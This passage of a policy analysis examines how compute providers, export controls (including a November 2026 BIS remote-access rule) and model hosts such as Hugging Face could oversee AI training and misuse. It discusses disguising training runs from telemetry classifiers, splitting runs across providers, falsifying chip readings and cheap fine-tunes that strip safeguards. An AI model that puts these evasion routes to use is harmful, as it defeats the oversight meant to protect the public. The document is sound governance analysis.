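|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run at the American threshold | 10^26 | 69 million | 29,000 for 100 days | $140 million |
| Training run at the EU threshold | 10^25 | 6.9 million | 2,900 for 100 days | $14 million |
| Fine-tune of an existing model | 10^21 | 700 | 8 for under 4 days | $1,400 |

The assumed speed could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies only about 2 × 10^14 FLOP a second per chip. A bill for 7 million chip-hours could therefore mean 10^25 FLOP or about half that. Readings from the chips, such as counts of executed instructions, would narrow the range. Providers would mainly need these readings for customers close to a threshold.

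A customer's total computing use is also only an upper limit on the size of its largest training run. Developers use chips for experiments and abandoned attempts as well, and Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the training itself. A large total is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that a customer has trained a model above the threshold.

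Even with these errors, a provider could hardly miss a large training run. The run at the EU threshold uses 10,000 times as many chip-hours as the fine-tune, and few customers ever order that much. But a fine-tune that removes a model's safeguards might cost no more than a start-up's routine experiment, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also cover a huge number of ordinary customers. Egan and Heim accept this limit, arguing that monitoring the computing behind every AI model would produce too much information to be useful and that other safeguards should deal with the smaller models. Compute providers are therefore well placed to find a new developer who rents thousands of chips, but not someone modifying open weights.

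### Telling training from inference

A customer with thousands of chips may be training a model or running one for many users. Telling the two apart, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification, relies on differences in how the chips work together.

When many chips train a model, each processes a share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then exchange their results before starting the next step. This produces heavy, regular traffic between machines and fairly constant use of the chips, with little traffic to the outside world. It also makes power consumption rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and communicating. During inference, requests arrive from outside at irregular times, and the weights don't change.

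Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider collect examples of known workloads on its own equipment and use them to build a classifier. Large customers would declare what they were doing, and the provider would follow up if the classifier's result didn't match. The evidence for this approach was thin in 2024. The cited classifiers could tell AI models of different designs apart with 95% accuracy, but researchers had mostly generated the test data themselves under fairly uniform conditions. Heim and colleagues also warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

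Researchers have since run more direct tests, including attempts to disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Over five rounds, they devised new disguises, then retrained a classifier to recognise them.

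Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 open models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied the power supply of a whole data centre, but with simulated data.

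| Measurement | Setting | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the chip | Real machines with up to 8 chips | 98.2% of classifications correct; 3% false alarms | 43–87% detected |
| Probe on the chip's power cables | One real chip | 97% of classifications correct | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Meter on the data centre's power supply | Simulation | At least 96% of training detected; 1% false alarms | At least 27% detected in five minutes; at least 87% over a day |

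In the tests with chip sensors, detection rates were lowest in an unusually difficult case, where the evader had studied the inner workings of an earlier classifier and the new classifier had not been trained on that disguise. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised training that ran across several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging for large runs, which always use many chips, but eight chips are far fewer than 2,900. None of the three studies tested a real cluster as large as a leading developer would rent.

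Disguises also require extra computing power. The ones Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. Kimpson and colleagues estimated from small-scale training that their most effective disguise would require 93% to 267% more computing to achieve the same result. That would add at least $13 million to the $14 million run in the earlier table, but less than $4,000 to the $1,400 fine-tune. The expense might discourage someone from hiding a large run, but it would hardly matter for a fine-tune.

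A classifier may recognise the fine-tune as training anyway, since Rahman and Tajdari included fine-tuning in their tests. That wouldn't help much, because most fine-tuning is harmless and the sensor readings don't reveal its purpose. False alarms are another reason to look only at large customers. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, a provider that tested 100,000 customers who were not training anything would wrongly flag 3,000 of them. If it first used billing records to select the 100 with the most chips, it would wrongly flag about three, and its staff could call them. Any other work with a similar rhythm can also falsely trigger the method of Kimpson and colleagues.

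### What remains hidden without code and data

Even a perfect classifier would not show a provider the training data, the safety tests, or whether a fine-tune removed safeguards. Customers can report all of these, but the provider cannot verify what they report.

This also limits enforcement. Heim and colleagues think a provider can easily close an account, but can't currently block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If a government ordered providers to stop running a dangerous open model, they could cut off any customer known to be using it, but they couldn't search for other copies without opening customers' files.

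Confidential computing may eventually get around this. Some chips, including the H100, can process data in a protected area without exposing it to the machine's owner. They can also produce evidence about that work for others to check. A developer might use these features to prove, without handing over the model, that it had run a certain safety test. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

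Confidential computing can also hide customers' activity from providers, and Egan and Heim point out that some cloud companies offer it for that purpose. A developer with something to hide would accept that protection and offer no evidence of what it was doing. The technology would help a regulator only if the law required large customers to supply such evidence as a condition of service.

### Privacy and trade secrets

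Cloud customers have good reasons to object to monitoring. A developer's data, code and model design are among its most valuable assets, and it may rent chips from a competitor. Foreign customers may also worry about the provider's government. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

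They reply that the most useful checks need only non-confidential information, most of which providers already collect. A company can't rent out chips without knowing how many a customer has and for how long. The scheme would also cover only a small number of large businesses, whose data usually has less protection under privacy law than that of individuals. Providers could keep the records themselves and inform the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Confidential computing could deal with questions that require more sensitive information.

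The reply is convincing for compute accounting, because a provider that adds up chip-hours learns nothing new and the customer's code stays private. But an AI developer might not want a government or rival cloud companies to know that it had just tripled its computing, since this could reveal when a new model was coming. So the law would need to limit who receives even simple billing data and what they may do with it.

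Workload classification is harder to defend on these grounds, because detailed measurements can reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips exposed the design and weights of models, and other research that reconstructed users' text. A provider that recorded such signals in full could end up holding the trade secrets it had promised not to inspect.

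Detection doesn't seem to need that much detail. Rahman and Tajdari got their results from one set of readings a second, and Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy fell only slightly when they reduced their sampling rate 256-fold. A regulator could therefore limit how often providers take readings and how long they keep them. With such limits, the privacy objection is a reason to design the checks carefully rather than to reject them. The part of the reply that relies on confidential computing is much weaker, because the tools it needs are not yet ready.

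### Training that a provider's records miss

Oversight through compute providers works best when a developer rents all its chips from one independent company. A developer could instead split its work among several providers so that each sees only part of it. Bank customers have split cash deposits in the same way to stay below reporting limits, a practice known as structuring.

Heim and colleagues argue that structuring, which means splitting a training run among providers to keep each share below a threshold, would be difficult for the most advanced models. Each new generation needs roughly ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten large providers. This argument holds only if the threshold rises as training runs grow. A fixed threshold such as the EU's soon falls far below the largest runs, and a developer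 whose run is slightly above it might need only two or three providers.

Splitting a run is also becoming easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes training methods in which groups of chips exchange results less often, so they can use slower connections. It concludes that these methods make structuring significantly more feasible, but is uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. It also warns that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly to keep up.

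Providers could detect more of these runs by comparing their customer lists, but competitors who share such information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what is allowed. They also suggest a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Matching lists would not help if a customer used a different shell company with each provider, so providers would still need good identity checks.

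A developer that uses its own chips leaves no records with a cloud provider. Egan and Heim want companies with very large computing facilities of their own to keep the same records as cloud providers. To enforce this, a regulator must first know who has the chips, and Heim and colleagues point to a register of chip sales as one way to find out. Such a register might help the regulator find a building with thousands of chips, but probably not everyone with the eight needed for a fine-tune.

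Heim and colleagues suggest inspections, protection for whistleblowers and licences that a provider could lose, to address the conflict of interest that arises when a provider is itself a developer or has invested in one. Independent measurements would also help. Gargiulo and Kulp note that whoever controls a machine's software can falsify the readings from its chips. This is a bigger problem with companies that run their own data centres than with ordinary cloud customers, who usually don't control the underlying system. It would be harder to deceive a regulator that had its own meter on the power supply, if the results of Kimpson and colleagues hold up outside a simulation.

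Regulators already list most of the large companies in this position. They can find Google without a customer check, although they may still want to verify its reports. The checks would add most when an unfamiliar company suddenly rents thousands of chips, so they can help keep a list of developers up to date, even if they can't replace it.

The growing use of compute after training could weaken these checks further. Many models now give better answers when they use more compute on each question, so a model trained below the threshold may become more capable because its user pays for more chip time. Training can also look more like inference, because in reinforcement learning a model generates many trial answers and the developer adjusts its weights according to how good they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may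 stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

Egan and Heim left inference out of their proposal. Providers could still count the chip-hours used for inference, because they charge the same whatever the chips are doing. But a threshold based on total use would also cover companies that have many users but have never trained a model.

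## Laws that make compute providers check their customers

Egan and Heim wanted compute providers to check all their largest customers, foreign and domestic. The US government has pursued parts of this idea since 2021, but only for foreign customers. Its first measures responded to hacking, while the later ones are meant to keep computing power away from Chinese companies.

### Two executive orders and a proposed rule

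In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. Hackers linked to Russia had recently broken into US government networks in the SolarWinds attack, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. According to Allison and Triolo, the plan stalled early in the Biden administration when industry objected. An executive order on AI revived it in October 2023, with a new focus on foreigners who use American clouds to train very large models.

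The Commerce Department set out the details in a proposed rule in January 2024. Providers would collect each foreign customer's name, address, telephone number, payment details and internet addresses, and identify the beneficial owners. They would also have to report when they learned that a foreign customer was arranging to train a large AI model. The report would cover the expected amount of computing, the start and finish dates, the model, and the customer's cybersecurity, including any past breaches. Companies that resell a provider's computing would have the same duties. The government could order a provider to close a customer's account if the customer was a malicious hacker or came from a country with a history of sponsoring cyberattacks.

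Allison and Triolo expected providers to depend on customers for information about safety testing and security breaches. The proposal's legal basis was also disputed. It relied heavily on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s law also used for American sanctions, and some legal scholars already thought presidents were overusing it. In France, a group of AI experts warned President Macron that the scheme could expose trade secrets and "reinforce American dominance".

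Allison and Triolo suggested an international alternative in which developers would report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. Cloud companies would only need to notice large training runs and ask for proof that the developer had filed its report.

The department planned to finish its rule by the end of 2024, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Trump revoked Biden's AI order when he returned to office in January 2025, which removed the basis for reports on training runs. His own 2021 order remained, but the government has since relied mainly on export controls.

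### Customer checks as a condition of buying chips

A government that controls the sale of chips can influence compute providers outside its territory. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls these sales. It measures a chip's computing power in **total processing performance (TPP)**, which combines the chip's speed with the precision of its calculations.

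In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its controls on sales to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers them case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions, including a know-your-customer duty. The Chinese buyer must describe how it prevents military users and other barred parties from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

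If a buyer rents the chips out, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, the condition would stop a customer from publishing open weights without American permission. It would be hard to enforce, because BIS would have to rely on a data centre in China to report its customers, and the data centre normally can't inspect their files.

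The conditions have barely been tested in practice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

### Renting chips that Chinese companies could not buy

Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting it abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the bureau's 2022 chip controls. Exporters now needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but the rule did not mention renting. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became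 leading importers of AI chips, as companies built data centres there that rented computing to Chinese customers.

The Biden administration tried a broader approach in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country group, and controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 BIS formally repealed most of it, including the control on model weights, and introduced a narrower rule about remote access.

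### Who needs a licence for remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the remote access rule on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for what is usually called AI.

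A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

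Before selling servers to a data centre in Norway, for example, a supplier is expected by BIS to obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a restricted use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt or get a licence.

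Under the presumption, a supplier that fails to ask questions could lose the sale, so it no longer gains the usual benefit from not looking. A supplier may still be reluctant to question its best customers. Lau and colleagues describe Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer that was accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. Nvidia has since announced it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

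The duty continues after delivery. If the Norwegian data centre later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, even though they haven't moved, and the data centre's operator needs a licence. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the rule applies to whoever has the chips, including companies that had no part in the original export.

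The checks also extend to customers' customers. A French company might rent chips in Norway to train a model for a Chinese company, help with that company's training, or provide it with a finished model. In its introduction to the rule, BIS treats all three as providing computing for the Chinese company. The Norwegian data centre can't easily observe any of these activities, so it will mostly depend on contracts that require the French company to disclose its own customers. It is also uncertain what counts as "providing" a model, including whether selling access to the model's outputs does.

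An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. BIS adds together the computing power at "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and data as a single system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule less clear about whether separate customers' chips are added together. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from one data centre, none would come close to the threshold, but together they would have about 15.8 million TPP.

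To continue, data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's publication. Applying by that date isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

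The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for shops and social media. The exemption applies only if the computing serves no other purpose, the system can't generate new content, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule's introduction contradicts this exemption by allowing data centres to continue serving these systems for only 90 days without a licence.

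The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of how data centre customers use them. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments monthly.

### What 12 million TPP can train

TPP is a measure of speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a company can use at once rather than how much computing it can use in total. The formula is

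TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

The bits are the binary digits a chip uses to represent each number. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which means about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, a common precision for training. A data centre therefore exceeds the threshold of 12 million when it provides 758 H100s to restricted companies. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 B300s would also be enough.

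The threshold's peak speed at 16 bits is

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP a second.

At 40% utilisation, the 758 H100s deliver 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second, or around 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Renting them for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $3.3 million. The table shows how long the same chips would need for the three kinds of work in the previous section.

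| Work | FLOP | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune of an existing model | 10^21 | 56 minutes |
| Training run at the EU threshold | 10^25 | 386 days |
| Training run at the American threshold | 10^26 | Almost 11 years |

A restricted company that stays just below the limit could therefore train a model above the EU threshold in about 13 months without anyone needing a licence. It could do so in half the time with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, because the H100 can do twice as many operations a second at half the precision. The chip's TPP is the same in both cases.

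The limit is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that an earlier American policy, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have let a customer import without a licence. The limit is also low compared with the roughly 2,900 H100s needed to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 100 days. A Chinese developer that wanted to finish such a run in a few months would need a data centre with a licence, or several unrelated data centres that each provided a smaller share. If it connected those data centres for one training run, BIS might argue that they were linked, but each operator might know only about its own share.

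Fine-tuning on eight chips involves far less than 12 million TPP, so the limit would not stop someone from removing an open model's safeguards, even if the data centre knew who they were.

### Headquarters or capability

The remote access rule restricts customers according to where they or their parent companies have their headquarters. A fallback for a list of developers that has grown too long would need to find anyone training a capable model, whatever their nationality. Imagine four unknown companies, each renting 3,000 H100s:

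- A Chinese company rents them in Norway.
- A Chinese company rents them in Virginia.
- A French company with no Chinese customers rents them in Norway.
- An American company rents them in Texas.

Each could train a model above the EU threshold in about 97 days, but the rule applies only to the Chinese company in Norway. The National Law Review explains that the rule doesn't cover computing rented from an American data centre, even by a Chinese company, because chips installed in the United States have never left the country. The 2024 proposal would probably have identified the customer in Virginia, but not the one in Texas.

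| Measure | Who makes the checks | Which customers | American customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | American cloud companies and resellers | All foreign customers, with reports on large training runs | No |
| January 2026 condition | Chinese chip buyers and their suppliers | Remote users from China and seven other places, with military users barred | No |
| November 2026 rule | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | Restricted companies using more than 12 million TPP | No |
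| Egan and Heim's scheme | American compute providers | All customers above a compute threshold | Yes |

The companies most affected by the November rule, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are also fairly easy to name. The rule can make their training slower or more expensive. It doesn't require them to test a model or protect its weights, although BIS could perhaps make these steps a condition of a licence, as it did with the transfer of weights in January.

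The rule could still make a broader duty easier to introduce. Katten advises data centres to identify their customers' beneficial owners, ask whether customers are training models, and record how much computing each group of related companies uses across linked sites. It also recommends contracts that allow audits and termination. A data centre that followed this advice would have most of the records that Egan and Heim's scheme needs. A legislature could then extend the checks to other customers without requiring providers to build a new system.

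Many data centres may choose a simpler way to comply, such as refusing Chinese-owned customers or limiting them to 700 H100s. They would then learn little about what anyone is training. The rule also doesn't require them to tell the government about large customers from other countries, such as a new French developer.

### Whether BIS can regulate renting

In its introduction to the rule, BIS argues that part of this duty dates from 2023, because the words "for an entity" in that year's controls already covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. If BIS is right, some suppliers that thought their business in Southeast Asia was legal had been breaking the law since 2023.

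BIS's own earlier statements make this difficult to believe. WilmerHale quotes BIS guidance that a service providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations) because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use through cloud services. The outgoing Congress described the bill as an expansion of the law and never passed it. BIS would have needed the bill much less if it already had this power.

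Even supporters of the new rule have said that the old controls left a gap. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the rule and said that China had been exploiting loopholes in export controls "for years". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past data centre projects "contestable".

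BIS has a stronger argument for the duties on future sales. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a supplier that ships servers to Norway is plainly exporting them. Refusing a licence because of how the buyer will use the goods is a normal part of export control. A new rental contract is harder to describe as a transfer, because the operator keeps the same chips in the same building. A court could therefore accept the checks by suppliers but reject the duty on operators of chips already in place. BIS could then influence new data centres but would have much less control over existing ones.

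Congress could settle the question for Chinese companies. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were trying in November to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. These included an updated version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips. The Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions, but Congress had not agreed on the final text by 1 December.

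None of this would authorize checks on domestic customers. An American company that rents chips in Texas exports nothing, so BIS has no transaction to license. The emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal concern threats from abroad. A fallback that covered every capable developer would need a new statute, and the long effort to pass even the Remote Access Security Act suggests that passing one could take years.

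### Customer checks outside the United States

The EU, the UK and China don't appear to have a close equivalent. The EU's AI Act regulates those who develop, supply or use AI, but it doesn't cover a company just because it rents out chips. The UK has no general AI statute. Chinese law requires many online services to register users under their real names. This helps identify a customer, but the authorities can't learn from it whether that customer is training a large model.

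Under the American rule, a European data centre may need to show its chip supplier that it checks who owns its customers, even though no European law requires it to look for large training runs. Using servers built outside the United States would not avoid this if they contained American chips. BIS usually makes an allowance for foreign products with a small share of American parts, but has withdrawn it for cases where the supplier knows of a restricted use. The United States can impose these checks as long as data centres depend on chips that it controls. The information from the checks serves American export policy, and European regulators would need their own law to obtain it.

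## Platforms that host model files and run other people's models

Customer checks at a data centre would not stop someone from renting eight chips for a few days to remove an open model's safeguards. To share the modified model, though, that person will probably upload it to one of a few well-known websites. The largest is Hugging Face, which had more than 18 million users and at least 3 million shared models in September 2026, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

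Hugging Face mainly hosts models, but it also runs many models on its own machines so that visitors can try them in a browser. A law could attach duties to either activity, though the company can see and control much more when it runs a model than when it stores one.

### Storing a model and running one

When someone uploads a model, the host receives a file of weights and usually a written description. It knows which account uploaded the file and how often people download it. But nobody can tell what a model will do just by reading its weights.

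An inference service handles every prompt and output, so it can check or record both, though it may promise its customers that it won't. It can also notice when one account makes similar requests for weeks.

| | Storing a file | Running a model |
|---|---|---|
| What the company can see | Weights, description, uploader's account, download count | Prompts, outputs, each user's account and history |
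| When it can intervene | Before each download | Before and after each request |
| What it can refuse | The whole model | A single request, a user or the whole model |
| Effect of removal | No new downloads, but existing copies still work | Users lose access through that service |

A model host has to make one decision that covers every future use of a file. An inference service can judge each request, so it can let a model restore an old family photograph and refuse when the next user asks it to undress someone. Inference services are therefore a better place than model hosts to control general-purpose tools.

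Duties on inference services would do less to limit fake sexual images than to limit misuse of the largest language models, because people can run many image models on an ordinary gaming computer instead.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) examines how Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and the image-model site Civitai decide what to allow. One case began in 2022, when the researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher further trained GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He then used the new model, GPT-4chan, to run a chatbot that posted on the forum more than 30,000 times.

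Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers. A graduate student gave it harmless tweets and received a racial slur in one reply and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in another. Hugging Face had no content policy for this kind of case. After three days its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he disapproved of the model but could leave it online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser version. The staff eventually blocked all access.

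Delangue's first plan would have kept the files available to researchers while making them harder for casual visitors to use. One reason to preserve researchers' access was that a model that produces hate speech can help them build software to detect it. One user objected to the block, writing that "a model is a tool".

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are both content and tools, and that each causes problems for moderators. A model can memorise and reproduce parts of its training data, so a file may contain a copyrighted or illegal image that nobody can see by opening it. As a tool, it can also produce material that was never in the training data, depending on what the user asks for. A moderator can usually decide whether a picture breaks a rule by looking at it, but to judge a model the same way, they would have to predict its response to every possible request.

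GitHub faced a similar difficulty with hacking tools. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers, and security researchers complained because they use such code to test defences. GitHub then revised its policy to allow such research but kept the right to restrict code that hackers were using in ongoing attacks, so whether it allowed a file could depend on how people were using it at the time.

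Many Civitai users shared models that made sexual images of real people. This problem was easier to recognise because the uploader often stated whose face a model would reproduce. A model of a real person can still have a lawful use. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* mentions two models of Vladimir Putin that people might use for satire, although the vast majority of the models in its investigation depicted female celebrities.

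### Checks a host can make on a file

A host can ask uploaders to prove who they are. This would help the host ban repeat offenders and might deter anyone who fears prosecution. But it would also drive away some researchers with good reasons to use a pseudonym, and a determined offender could use somebody else's account. A host could reduce the burden by asking for identification only when a model becomes popular or belongs to a risky category.

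A host can also gate downloads by making people log in, accept a licence or wait for the uploader's approval. Gating keeps out casual users and gives investigators a list of who received the first copies, but it can't control what the recipients do with them.

To stop a banned file from being uploaded again, a host can calculate a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and block any upload with the same hash. This is quick and almost never blocks the wrong file. But changing one of the billions of weights produces a different hash, so the method only catches exact copies.

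Comparing the weights themselves would catch more. A lightly modified model usually stays close to the original, and a host could measure how close with

distance = ‖new weights − old weights‖ / ‖old weights‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. A result near zero suggests that one model is a copy of the other. An uploader could evade a simple version of this test by rearranging the units inside the model, which changes the order of the weights without changing any output. The test also can't tell a harmful modification from a useful one. A version with its safeguards removed might be just as close to the original as one with better legal drafting.

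The most direct check is to run the model on a set of test requests. Suppose this takes ten minutes on one chip at $2 an hour. Testing 2.9 million models would then cost about $970,000, which seems affordable for a big platform, though the largest models would need many chips each. Interpreting the results is harder, because a model may refuse the test requests but comply when someone words them differently, and a general-purpose model may fail even though most people use it for harmless work.

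Hugging Face already scans every public model for malicious software and leaked data, using its own tools and outside scanners, according to Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA*, an interview with the company's head of product, Jeff Boudier. It also introduced Safetensors, a standard file format that, unlike an older one, can't run hidden code when someone opens the file. These measures protect the person who downloads a model, but not anyone that person later targets. Hugging Face has put less effort into protecting those people, as the economics of platforms would predict.

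### Thousands of models of real people

Most people who make a deepfake model, which reproduces a particular person's face or body, start from an existing image model. They often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If a layer of the model has a square table of weights *W*, with *d* rows and *d* columns, LoRA calculates

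new weights = *W* + *BA*,

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. With *d* at 4,096 and *r* at 16, the original table has about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together have about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. The additions are therefore small files that people can make quickly on a consumer computer. No compute provider needs to be involved, so the site where people share the files may be the only company that could notice them.

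Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 deepfake variants of image models. They searched the names, descriptions and tags of thousands of downloadable image models on Hugging Face and Civitai, according to *Deepfakes on Demand*, Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of their work. About 96% of the deepfake models targeted women, and many showed signs that the uploader intended them for making sexual images of people without their consent.

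The researchers relied on uploaders' descriptions and did not run each model, so the count could include some models that work badly and miss others with coded names. But the platforms could have found these files with little effort, because the uploaders had labelled them in public. The platforms' terms of service already prohibited such models. In this case, the weak point in the coverage formula was the share of models that hosts acted on, not the share they could recognise.

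Civitai, which was in a dispute with its payment processors, later promised to remove all deepfake models of identifiable people. The Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the decision in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* and expected it to cover all 35,000 models in the study. Users then uploaded some of the deleted files to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found about 5,000. If all of these were among the 35,000, roughly one in seven reappeared on one rival site. The share that survived elsewhere is probably higher, since nobody counted the copies on smaller sites or private computers.

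Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that its journalists sent Hugging Face links to models designed to make sexual images of celebrities, including teenagers. The company removed only some of them.

### The 2026 audit of Hugging Face Spaces

Hugging Face has more control over its Spaces, which are small web applications that users write and the company runs on its machines. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, tested how well Spaces prevent non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three tests.

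| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the code | A language model read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video | 3% checked outputs; none checked prompts or input images |
| What the models can do | Researchers asked nine models behind highly ranked image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated person | Seven complied |
| What users ask for | Researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces and logged requests for a week | 73% of 1,081 requests were sexual |

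For the code review, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on 25 June 2026. They reviewed nearly 500, of which about 15 (3%) had output checks. Most of these used a standard tool that examines each new image and returns an error if it finds explicit content.

A review of a Space's code can miss safeguards elsewhere. The model might refuse a request, or the Space might send the request to an outside service with its own filter. The language model may also have misread some of the code. The researchers therefore tested nine of the underlying models directly, using one simple request and no tricks to get past a refusal. Nine models are too few to estimate what proportion of all image models would comply, but the result makes it unlikely that safeguards inside the models explain the lack of checks in the code.

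In the third test, users of the researchers' Spaces received an error message instead of an image. A second language model sorted the requests, which were in 33 languages, and the researchers checked a sample of its work by hand. Of the roughly 790 sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

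Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual, but that claim is doubtful. They removed duplicates, but people who received an error may have reworded and resubmitted their requests, and each new wording would have counted. People who wanted to remove the background from a photograph may also have preferred a popular Space to an unknown one. The researchers deliberately recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they can't say how many people made the requests. They also don't know how many of the pictures showed real people.

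The percentages may therefore be wrong for Hugging Face as a whole. But an image-editing service should expect such requests even if the rate of misuse is much lower. Spaces that nobody had promoted received about 50 attempts in a week to make sexual images of minors, which is enough to justify safeguards.

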